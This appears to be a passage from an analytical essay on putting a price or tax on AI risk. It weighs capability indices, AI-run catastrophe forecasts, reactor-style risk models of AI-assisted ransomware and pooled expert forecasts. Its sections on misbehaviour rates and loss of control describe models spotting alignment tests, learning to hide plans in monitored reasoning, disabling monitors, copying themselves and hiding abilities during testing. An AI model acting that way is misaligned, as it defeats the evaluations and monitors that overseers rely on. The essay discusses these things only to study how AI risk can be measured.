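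These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOPs and fairly easy tests, and Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models. But compute is a poor guide to capability at the frontier too. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, and McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the compute involved. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet about as much now as it did in 2019.

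### How capability depends on loss

A lower loss usually makes a model more capable, but developers have other ways to improve it. One is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing his own company's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but adds that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

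Scores like these come from a capability index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale so people can compare models evaluated on different tests. On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 about 153 in December 2025. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's data show little difference in pretraining between the two models. Tracking only pretraining loss would therefore have missed nearly all of the 27-point gain.

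Ivanov measured the drift in the 19 downloadable models. A linear formula using only a model's loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI, so loss does help predict capability. But for a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best downloadable models improved overall. An estimate of capability from loss would therefore go out of date within a year or two.

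The ECI avoids this problem because it measures capability directly, and its trend is fairly regular. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. But progress sped up at about that time on only three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a measure based on coding problems where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry's trend therefore depends partly on which company leads.

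Points on the index also don't have a fixed meaning, as degrees do. A rise from 100 to 110 equals a rise from 160 to 170 only under the statistical assumptions that Epoch AI uses to build the scale. Epoch AI revised its method in 2026, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. That uncertainty is large compared with the gaps between leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised the top score from 161.7 to 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. A tax on advancing the frontier would have charged Anthropic for a 0.8-point gain that may not have been real.

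### Forecasts that link capability to catastrophe

Better scaling laws and indices would still measure only how compute affects capability, leaving out the second factor, which is how capability affects the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to estimate this missing quantity. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the forecasters are the four highest-scoring eligible models on the ECI, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch they were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk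 Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The process runs weekly, and the headline figure is the equally weighted median of the four forecasts.

The models gave these probabilities of a global catastrophe on 10 September:

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

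The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because that median is halfway between the middle two forecasts, the other three models must all have been at 4.5% or above, well above Opus 5. Human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier gave 2%.

AIRO goes further than most statements of p(doom), because it asks how the probability changes with capability. Each model first forecasts the top ECI score six months ahead. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumes that the score reaches the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gives a one-in-four chance of exceeding, and estimates the risk again. The forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42:

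0.47% × 1.42 ≈ 0.67%.

This resembles EPA's second model run, which adds a pulse of emissions. A global catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, so the extra 0.2 percentage points amount to at least 1.6 million expected deaths.

Setting a price would require expressing this increase as a rate per index point, which depends on how far the assumed score is above the score behind the original forecast. If the difference were 4 points, each point would add about 0.05 percentage points of risk, or at least 400,000 expected deaths. If it were 8 points, the figures would be half as large. The difference is also slightly imprecise, because the original forecast averages over every score the model allows, and each of the four models has its own 75th percentile.

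### Why the factor of 1.42 is not a response coefficient

The forecast is still an elicited probability, though it comes from AI models, whose good record on ordinary questions doesn't extend to events this rare. The four models also search the same web, where they can find what people have already said about AI risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between estimates of climate sensitivity from cloud physics and from ancient ice.

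A bigger problem for a tax is that the factor, like any conditional forecast, may reflect a correlation rather than an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance of a reckless race between companies. In a race, the chance of a high ECI score is 40% and the risk of catastrophe is 0.80%. Without a race, the chance of a high score is 10% and the risk is 0.14%. Suppose also that the score itself has no effect on the risk. The average risk is then 0.47%. A race lies behind 80% of the high scores, so the risk given a high score is

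0.8 × 0.80% + 0.2 × 0.14% ≈ 0.67%.

This reproduces AIRO's result even though capability has no effect. A tax that lowered the score without ending the race would not save any lives. The correlation could also understate how dangerous capability is, because governments alarmed by high scores might impose safeguards.

Alexander describes a possible remedy, in which forecasters include the race, the safeguards and other relevant conditions in the question and vary only the capability. Ten conditions with two states each make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but an AI forecaster could do it for a modest fee. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has yet studied how well it works. Somebody would still have to choose the ten conditions, and the forecasts would be wrong if an important one were missing.

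The factor may also reflect the timing of a catastrophe more than its overall likelihood. An unusually high score in March 2027 suggests that AI is advancing quickly, which could bring dangers forward from the 2030s to before 2030. That would raise the 2030 forecast even if the total risk stayed the same. AIRO estimates that the risk up to 2030 is less than a tenth of the risk up to 2050, so a factor for 2030 is little help in estimating most of the harm that a tax would have to cover.

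The models may also be wrong about capabilities. Alexander writes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. If the same bias affects the ECI forecasts, more than a quarter of scores will fall above the forecasts' 75th percentile.

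Even a correct causal estimate would apply only to the way companies reach high scores today, because the index has no fixed relation to danger. Two models can have the same ECI score while one of them is much better at designing viruses. A model also has the same score whether anyone can download it or it is locked in a company's data centre. A tax could change the relation between score and danger. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. If a tax on training compute had the same effect, companies could reach the same score by a riskier route, and the old estimate of risk per point would be too low.

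### Rates of misbehaviour

Researchers could count how often AI systems do something dangerous instead of measuring their capabilities. They might give a model 10,000 tasks and record how many times it lies to its operators, disables a monitor or tries to copy itself. The resulting frequency would be closer to an insurer's accident records than to anyone's p(doom). Researchers can also run the same tasks with and without a particular safeguard to see how it changes the rate. Among the candidates here, only misbehaviour rates let researchers measure an effect on dangerous conduct by experiment.

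The rate of a rare behaviour is hard to measure, however. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 test tasks, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the standard 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, it would misbehave about 300,000 times in a billion tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, researchers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

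Models also behave differently when they notice a test, and they are getting better at noticing. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Suppose a model recognises 90% of alignment tests and behaves perfectly in those. Researchers would then measure a tenth of the rate of misbehaviour in real use. They could correct for this if they knew the 90% figure, but if the model recognised every test, they would measure a rate of zero and could not work out the real rate from it.

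Some related measurements also shift easily with training. In April 2026, METR published an experiment on whether models can follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. Human and automated monitors read that reasoning to catch misconduct, so a model that can control it could hide its plans. A small amount of extra training raised four models' average success rate from 2.9% to 8.8% on tasks unlike those in the training. ECS would be of little use as a basis for a damage price if a few days' work could triple it.

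The largest gap comes after the misbehaviour. A rate of deception has to pass through several more steps before it becomes a price:

expected loss = number of tasks × misbehaviour rate × share that monitors miss × chance that a missed act leads to catastrophe × loss.

Researchers can estimate the share of misconduct that monitors miss by planting known cases and counting how many go undetected. But no missed act has ever led to a global catastrophe, so researchers still have to rely on people's estimates of the probability that one will.

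### The candidates on the four tests

None of the candidates passes all four tests for an anchor.

| Candidate | Well defined | Stable | Independent evidence | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per unit of compute | Yes, within one company | Shifts as methods improve | Some, from several companies and downloadable models | Yes, with every new model |
| ECI points per unit of compute | Roughly, because a point has no physical meaning | No, since methods change what compute buys | Some, from many benchmarks | Yes, with every new model |
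| AIRO's factor for catastrophe risk | The event is, the step in capability less so | Unknown, and the forecasters change | Little, with four models from two companies | The ECI forecast is, the catastrophe forecast hardly |
| Misbehaviour rate | Yes, for a given test | No, it changes with training and when models spot tests | Some, from tests and monitored use | Yes, but only for the rate |

Loss is the best of these measures, though companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses harder to compare. It would probably become a worse measure once money depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to words that do occur, but could still be extremely capable.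 A company could use subtler tricks of this kind to make a powerful model look weak and pay less tax. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the crude tricks, and they still support a limit on perplexity as one part of a slowdown.

Pachocki's proposal needs less from the measure than a tax would. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit can be useful if danger generally rises as loss falls, even if nobody knows by how much. Tax officials need to know how much, and none of the more reliable measurements in the table show that. Some researchers are trying to go further by working out what a given benchmark score means for the success of a particular kind of attack.

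## The view that step-by-step risk models can supply the anchor

In the early 1970s, US officials wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down, although no commercial plant of the standard types had ever done so. Engineers broke the accident into smaller failures that had happened, such as stuck valves and pumps that wouldn't start, and combined their rates. This technique, probabilistic risk assessment, appeals to people who want a firmer basis for pricing AI risk. No one has seen an AI catastrophe, but some of the steps that could lead to one happen every day. A model of those steps could also estimate how much harm a given gain in capability adds, which a capability index doesn't show.

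### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission had previously relied on an estimate much closer to p(doom). The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 government report on an accident that could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

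In 1972 the Commission tried a different approach. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 60 people in a three-year study. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or doesn't. Every path ends with the reactor core either safe or melted. To estimate the probability of each branch, the team needed to know how often whole safety systems fail, but many systems had no such data. Engineers did have failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, so the team drew fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it.

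To take invented numbers, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two emergency pumps stand ready, either of which can cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of a melted core by this path is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year.

If both pumps depend on one power supply that fails one time in 1,000, a melted core becomes about eleven times as likely, because a single fault can disable both pumps. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

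Rasmussen's team added up the paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They said their accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. They then matched the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, in 140,000 combinations. They estimated that most core melts would kill nobody, and that an accident killing 1,000 people or more had a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year.

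The team couldn't prove they had found every way a disaster could happen, but the physics let them narrow the search. A large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, and they knew what could make fuel melt.

### How the reactor estimates held up

Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, partly because the data were thin and the team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study implied. On the other hand, the study overstated some risks by giving operators no credit for improvising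 in an emergency. Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the final probability was too high or too low.

In January 1979 the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction matters for a tax because a model that overstates every risk tenfold can still rank designs correctly, but a tax based on it would be ten times too high.

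Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It began with a small loss of coolant, which operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had identified both small coolant losses and operator error as important sources of risk. The accident restored the method's reputation, according to the agency's historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The NRC now uses the method alongside engineers' judgement in much of its regulation.

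The Three Mile Island accident was some evidence against the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. US reactors of the types in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years by 1975, and about 50 were operating, so the total by early 1979 was roughly 400. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%, or about 10% at the pessimistic end of the team's range. One accident can't settle the rate, but this one fits the wider uncertainty that Lewis and colleagues wanted.

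People close to the industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that its average was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, cites the electricity industry's research institute, which accepted that the error bars might be too small, but not necessarily by much.

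The record since then suggests that the average was not too high. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out backup power at Fukushima, and three reactors of a type covered by the study melted down. With Three Mile Island, that makes four melted cores in somewhat under 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, where Rasmussen's rate for US plants would imply less than one. But one tsunami caused three of the four, so the record is clearer evidence against the study's treatment of common causes than against its failure rates for pumps and valves.

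An AI risk estimate as accurate as the reactor estimate would still be a great improvement. The reactor estimate was probably wrong by less than a factor of ten, while forecasts of extinction from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### SaferAI's method

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI. They did the work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, and developed the method by applying it to cybercrime, where AI already helps attackers and most of the harm can be measured in money.

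They begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, that past attacks resemble, and where AI is likely to make a difference. Each scenario then becomes a product of four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

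The chance of success breaks down further into the stages of an attack, all of which have to succeed.

Next they estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics and reports of past incidents. A specialist reviews the numbers. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This was a small test, but it would hardly work for a p(doom), because nobody would know which number was false.

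The researchers use benchmarks to estimate how AI affects each factor. For each one, they pick the benchmark with the most relevant tasks and rank those tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again.

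By repeating the question for about five tasks, researchers can trace a curve from benchmark score to risk. When a company releases a new model, they can use its score to estimate its risk from the curve without another survey. The slope of the curve is the missing half of dp/dx, the harm added per unit of capability, although the harm is ordinary crime rather than catastrophe.

In the last step, a computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible damage instead of a single figure.

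Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in damage. In an invented example without AI, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. With AI, 120 gangs each make 15 attempts a year, 7% succeed, and each success does $250,000 of damage. No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than triples to $31.5 million. A tax on AI would aim to cover the $21.5 million difference.

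### The cybercrime results

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine step-by-step risk models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. The models use two benchmarks, one made of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the attacks depend on.

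Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them, which takes weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

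In seven of the nine risk models, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. It was higher still with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In some models AI raised the damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making each attack more likely to succeed or more harmful.

In the two remaining models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would hinder the most skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found that the estimates were flawed because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the no-AI figures had. The narrower ranges excluded rare, very costly outcomes, which lowered the average. A tax calculated from these two models would have been negative, partly because of this flaw.

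The human and simulated experts could be compared only on the ransomware model. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage done were as much as 70% lower than the humans'. After the simulation multiplied everything together, the humans' estimate of the added risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

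The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about more capable AI. A few very high estimates pulled their average total above the middle half of the distribution. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI figure and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. With only nine experts, slips like these matter. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

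### Whether smaller steps make the total firmer

As with climate sensitivity, breaking the estimate into smaller questions makes it easier to check and correct. Errors in the steps may also partly cancel. If each of ten steps is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about nine (2 to the power of √10). That range is wide, but narrower than the spread of opinion about extinction.

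But the errors may not be independent. An expert who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do will probably underestimate its effect on every factor. If all ten estimates are too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 1,024.

The steps themselves can be correlated as well. Imagine an attack with five stages, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 3% chance of overall success. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each stage 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each stage still succeeds half the time on average, but the overall chance is now

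½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%.

SaferAI's method partly addresses this problem by having experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. In the example, the right answer for the second stage is 82%, because most attackers who get that far are skilled. But the experts have to make this adjustment in their heads. The method also leaves out some links between factors, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it works more often.

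*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so much of the criticism comes from people who want these models to succeed. They point out that a model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most models assume no correlations, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Estimating all 45 correlations would mean asking experts for more numbers, which would also be uncertain.

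Adding steps can even make an estimate worse. Somebody who knows how often hackers break into company networks can estimate that rate directly, without listing the ways in. When researchers split the question into steps, they have to choose particular routes, and each expert may picture a different attack. The combined answers might then describe an attack that nobody had in mind. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting where good data exist on the outcome as a whole. Workshop participants worried that very detailed models look more accurate than they are.

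### Pathways that nobody listed

Lewis and colleagues held that no fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, so analysts have to show that the risk they left out is small. Rasmussen's team could at least rely on the fact that fuel had to melt before a reactor accident could become a catastrophe. Researchers know of no single physical event that must happen in every AI catastrophe.

Modelers usually account for routes to harm that a model leaves out by adding a "leak" term, which is an extra probability that the harm happens some other way. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also chose scenarios that resemble past attacks, and acknowledge that this could miss new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk.

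A tax authority could make some use of a lower bound by charging for the harm it can show and accepting that the rate is too low. But the figure is a lower bound only if the estimates for the listed pathways are not too high. It may also be far below the real risk, because the method probably underestimates fat tails. Experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average damage, not how bad the worst single attack could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

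Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues tried to make the list of pathways more complete in a 2025 paper on adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, their framework begins with the AI system rather than with known kinds of attack. Assessors go through a catalogue of its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace routes forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and consider what could go wrong through incompetence as well as competence. For the likelihood, the framework suggests

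P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors give a broad probability band instead of an exact figure, and record their assumptions. This is more systematic than picking nine scenarios, though Murray and colleagues find that the number of possible scenarios could be overwhelming. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too wide to use for setting a tax rate.

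### What researchers can check

Researchers can test some parts of a risk model. An uplift study compares how well two groups of people do a task, one with access to an AI and one without. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before such studies take place. One of their ransomware models predicts a rise in a particular kind of attack once AI can solve all the tasks in one of the benchmarks. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice, so if it doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong.

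Real-world checks are still hard to interpret. AI improves while criminals change their methods and companies strengthen their defences, so a steady number of attacks could mean that AI doesn't help attackers or that it helps both sides equally. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and the records that exist rarely show whether AI was used. Jackson and colleagues add that the no-AI baseline is disappearing because attackers are using AI for more of their work.

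Researchers can't test models of catastrophes in the usual way, by comparing predictions with outcomes, and the workshop found no full substitute. They can vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer most, or compare several models built on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models with very different damage estimates may still agree on which safeguard works best, and that this agreement may matter more than accuracy. Such agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't make the models' absolute numbers safe to use, as the NRC's staff learned in 1979.

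### Misuse and loss of control

These models are credible mostly because of evidence from past crimes. Ransomware gangs have attacked thousands of companies, and security specialists share a standard catalogue of the steps they take. Biological attacks are much rarer, but thirty years without a given kind of attack still shows, with 95% confidence, that its average yearly probability over that period was below about 10%. That limit is too loose to set a price and doesn't directly apply to a future with better AI, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

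Modelers have much less to base an estimate on for loss of control. Murray and colleagues note that the danger comes from the AI itself, so a model cannot start from the level of risk without AI. Jackson and colleagues add that researchers have no past cases to help them map the possible routes to loss of control, and no agreed list of steps.

| What the model needs | Reactor core melt | Ransomware with AI | Loss of control |
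|---|---|---|---|
| How often the sequence starts | Plant records | Incomplete crime data | Very few incidents |
| Chance that each step happens | Mostly component failure data | Crime data, with experts' estimates of AI's effect | Experts' estimates |
| List of pathways | Engineering and physics | Catalogue of known attacks | No agreed list |
| Later check | Operating record | Crime trends and uplift studies | Tests that the AI may recognise |

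The common-cause problem is also worse for AI than for machinery such as pumps, because an AI that wanted to escape control might deliberately work against every safeguard at once. It might also hide its abilities during testing, which would make every benchmark score, and every estimate based on one, too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such a hidden error would outweigh every other number in their models if they included it.

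Almost every number in a step-by-step model of losing control of AI has to come from somebody's judgement, so its overall risk estimate can be no more reliable than those judgements. The model can still show people which safeguards they are counting on.

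## The view that pooled judgement is enough to price the risk

If models of AI catastrophe rely on people's judgement at nearly every step, officials could skip the models and collect the judgements directly. Defenders of this approach argue that a government acts on some probability whether or not it states one, and that many careful people together will usually estimate it better than one official alone. They can accept that a pooled forecast isn't an anchor like climate sensitivity and still make this argument.

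Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI already assume that the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly any of them say what probability they are starting from. Karger wanted to publish what experts and accurate forecasters believe so that people could argue with it, even if both groups turned out to be wrong.

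Pooling also has a statistical justification. If 100 people estimate a quantity and each is typically off by 10 units in a random direction, their average will typically be off by only about 1, because most of the errors cancel. But a mistake they all share doesn't cancel, however many people are added.

The approach has worked well in geopolitics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA from 2011 to 2015 showed that organisers could find unusually accurate people and methods by scoring forecasts. The best performers became known as superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy persisted for several years.

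### What Jones's calculation needs

US regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. To an average American, avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000,

which is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, spreads this sum over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive and gets 5 to 10% of income a year. The calculation ignores future generations entirely. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones doubts that anyone would call that response optimal.

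A large willingness to pay justifies spending only if the spending works. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies

share spent / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life. Their product is 1.8%, so the government should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

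The full model allows for diminishing returns and for some risk that no amount of money can remove. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Money could remove half of that, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. This is so much more than 1.8% because spending is assumed to be more effective. At the baseline solution, raising spending by 1% cuts the risk by about 0.27%, 27 times the effect that Jones assumed in the cautious calculation. Jones has no data for either figure.

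To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The other two rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Simulations | Average best spending | Runs that justify at least 1% of GDP | Runs that justify nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
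| Baseline | 8.1% of GDP | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Some weight on future generations | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in 65.1% of runs, but that is a share of the combinations of inputs Jones chose to consider, so it is weak evidence of how likely the policy is to be right. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the model's optimal spending is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2050 was 1.1% among AI experts and 0.03% among superforecasters. The experts' forecast would justify spending about 17% of GDP a year and the superforecasters' would justify nothing, so somebody has to decide whose judgement to pool before using the model.

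Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commented on the paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he praises its boldness and urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. He also restates Jones's condition as a rule that a country should keep spending until one more dollar per person lowers the probability of extinction by only one in ten million. Like a corrective tax, this rule depends on the slope of the risk, but with respect to safety spending rather than computing. Lashkari puts question marks next to Jones's value for effectiveness.

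Other comments concern what the money would buy. In the pandemic, people could see the deaths and the cost of staying at home, but the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody is sure which investments would reduce it. A government also can't easily buy safety separately, because most proposals for making AI safer affect how companies develop it. Lashkari adds that governments will learn about the danger as they go, whereas in the model they choose only once.

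Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. The model can't be used to set the tax rate, because it contains no estimate of how much risk an extra chip adds.

### The forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate, and the institute paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In May and June 2026 it asked similar questions in the ninth wave of its regular surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. All the figures below are medians for disasters caused by AI. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people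 left alive.

| Forecasters | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Global catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Global catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
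| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | Global catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Global catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two outcomes affect a price very differently. The AI experts' 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050 means about 88 million expected deaths, and their remaining 3.9% chance of a lesser catastrophe adds at least 31 million. Extinction therefore makes up most of the expected loss unless the lesser catastrophe would kill far more than 10% of people. On the superforecasters' figures, extinction accounts for 2.4 million expected deaths and lesser catastrophes for at least 5.6 million.

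Jones's formula also treats extinction and catastrophe differently. In an extinction everyone dies, but in a catastrophe that kills exactly 10% of people, each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying. LEAP's 2% forecast for 2050 would then give the average person a 0.2% risk of death. Avoiding that risk is worth $20,000 to an American, but treating the 2% as a probability of extinction would give a value of $200,000.

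Between 2022 and 2026, the experts' median forecast for a catastrophe by 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, even though AI advanced faster than most forecasters had expected. The two panels contained different people, so the fall doesn't show that anyone became less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, according to a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

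The forecasters also put different amounts of thought into their figures. Tournament participants argued for months, while the LEAP experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, which covered many questions. The experts still wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers across those surveys.

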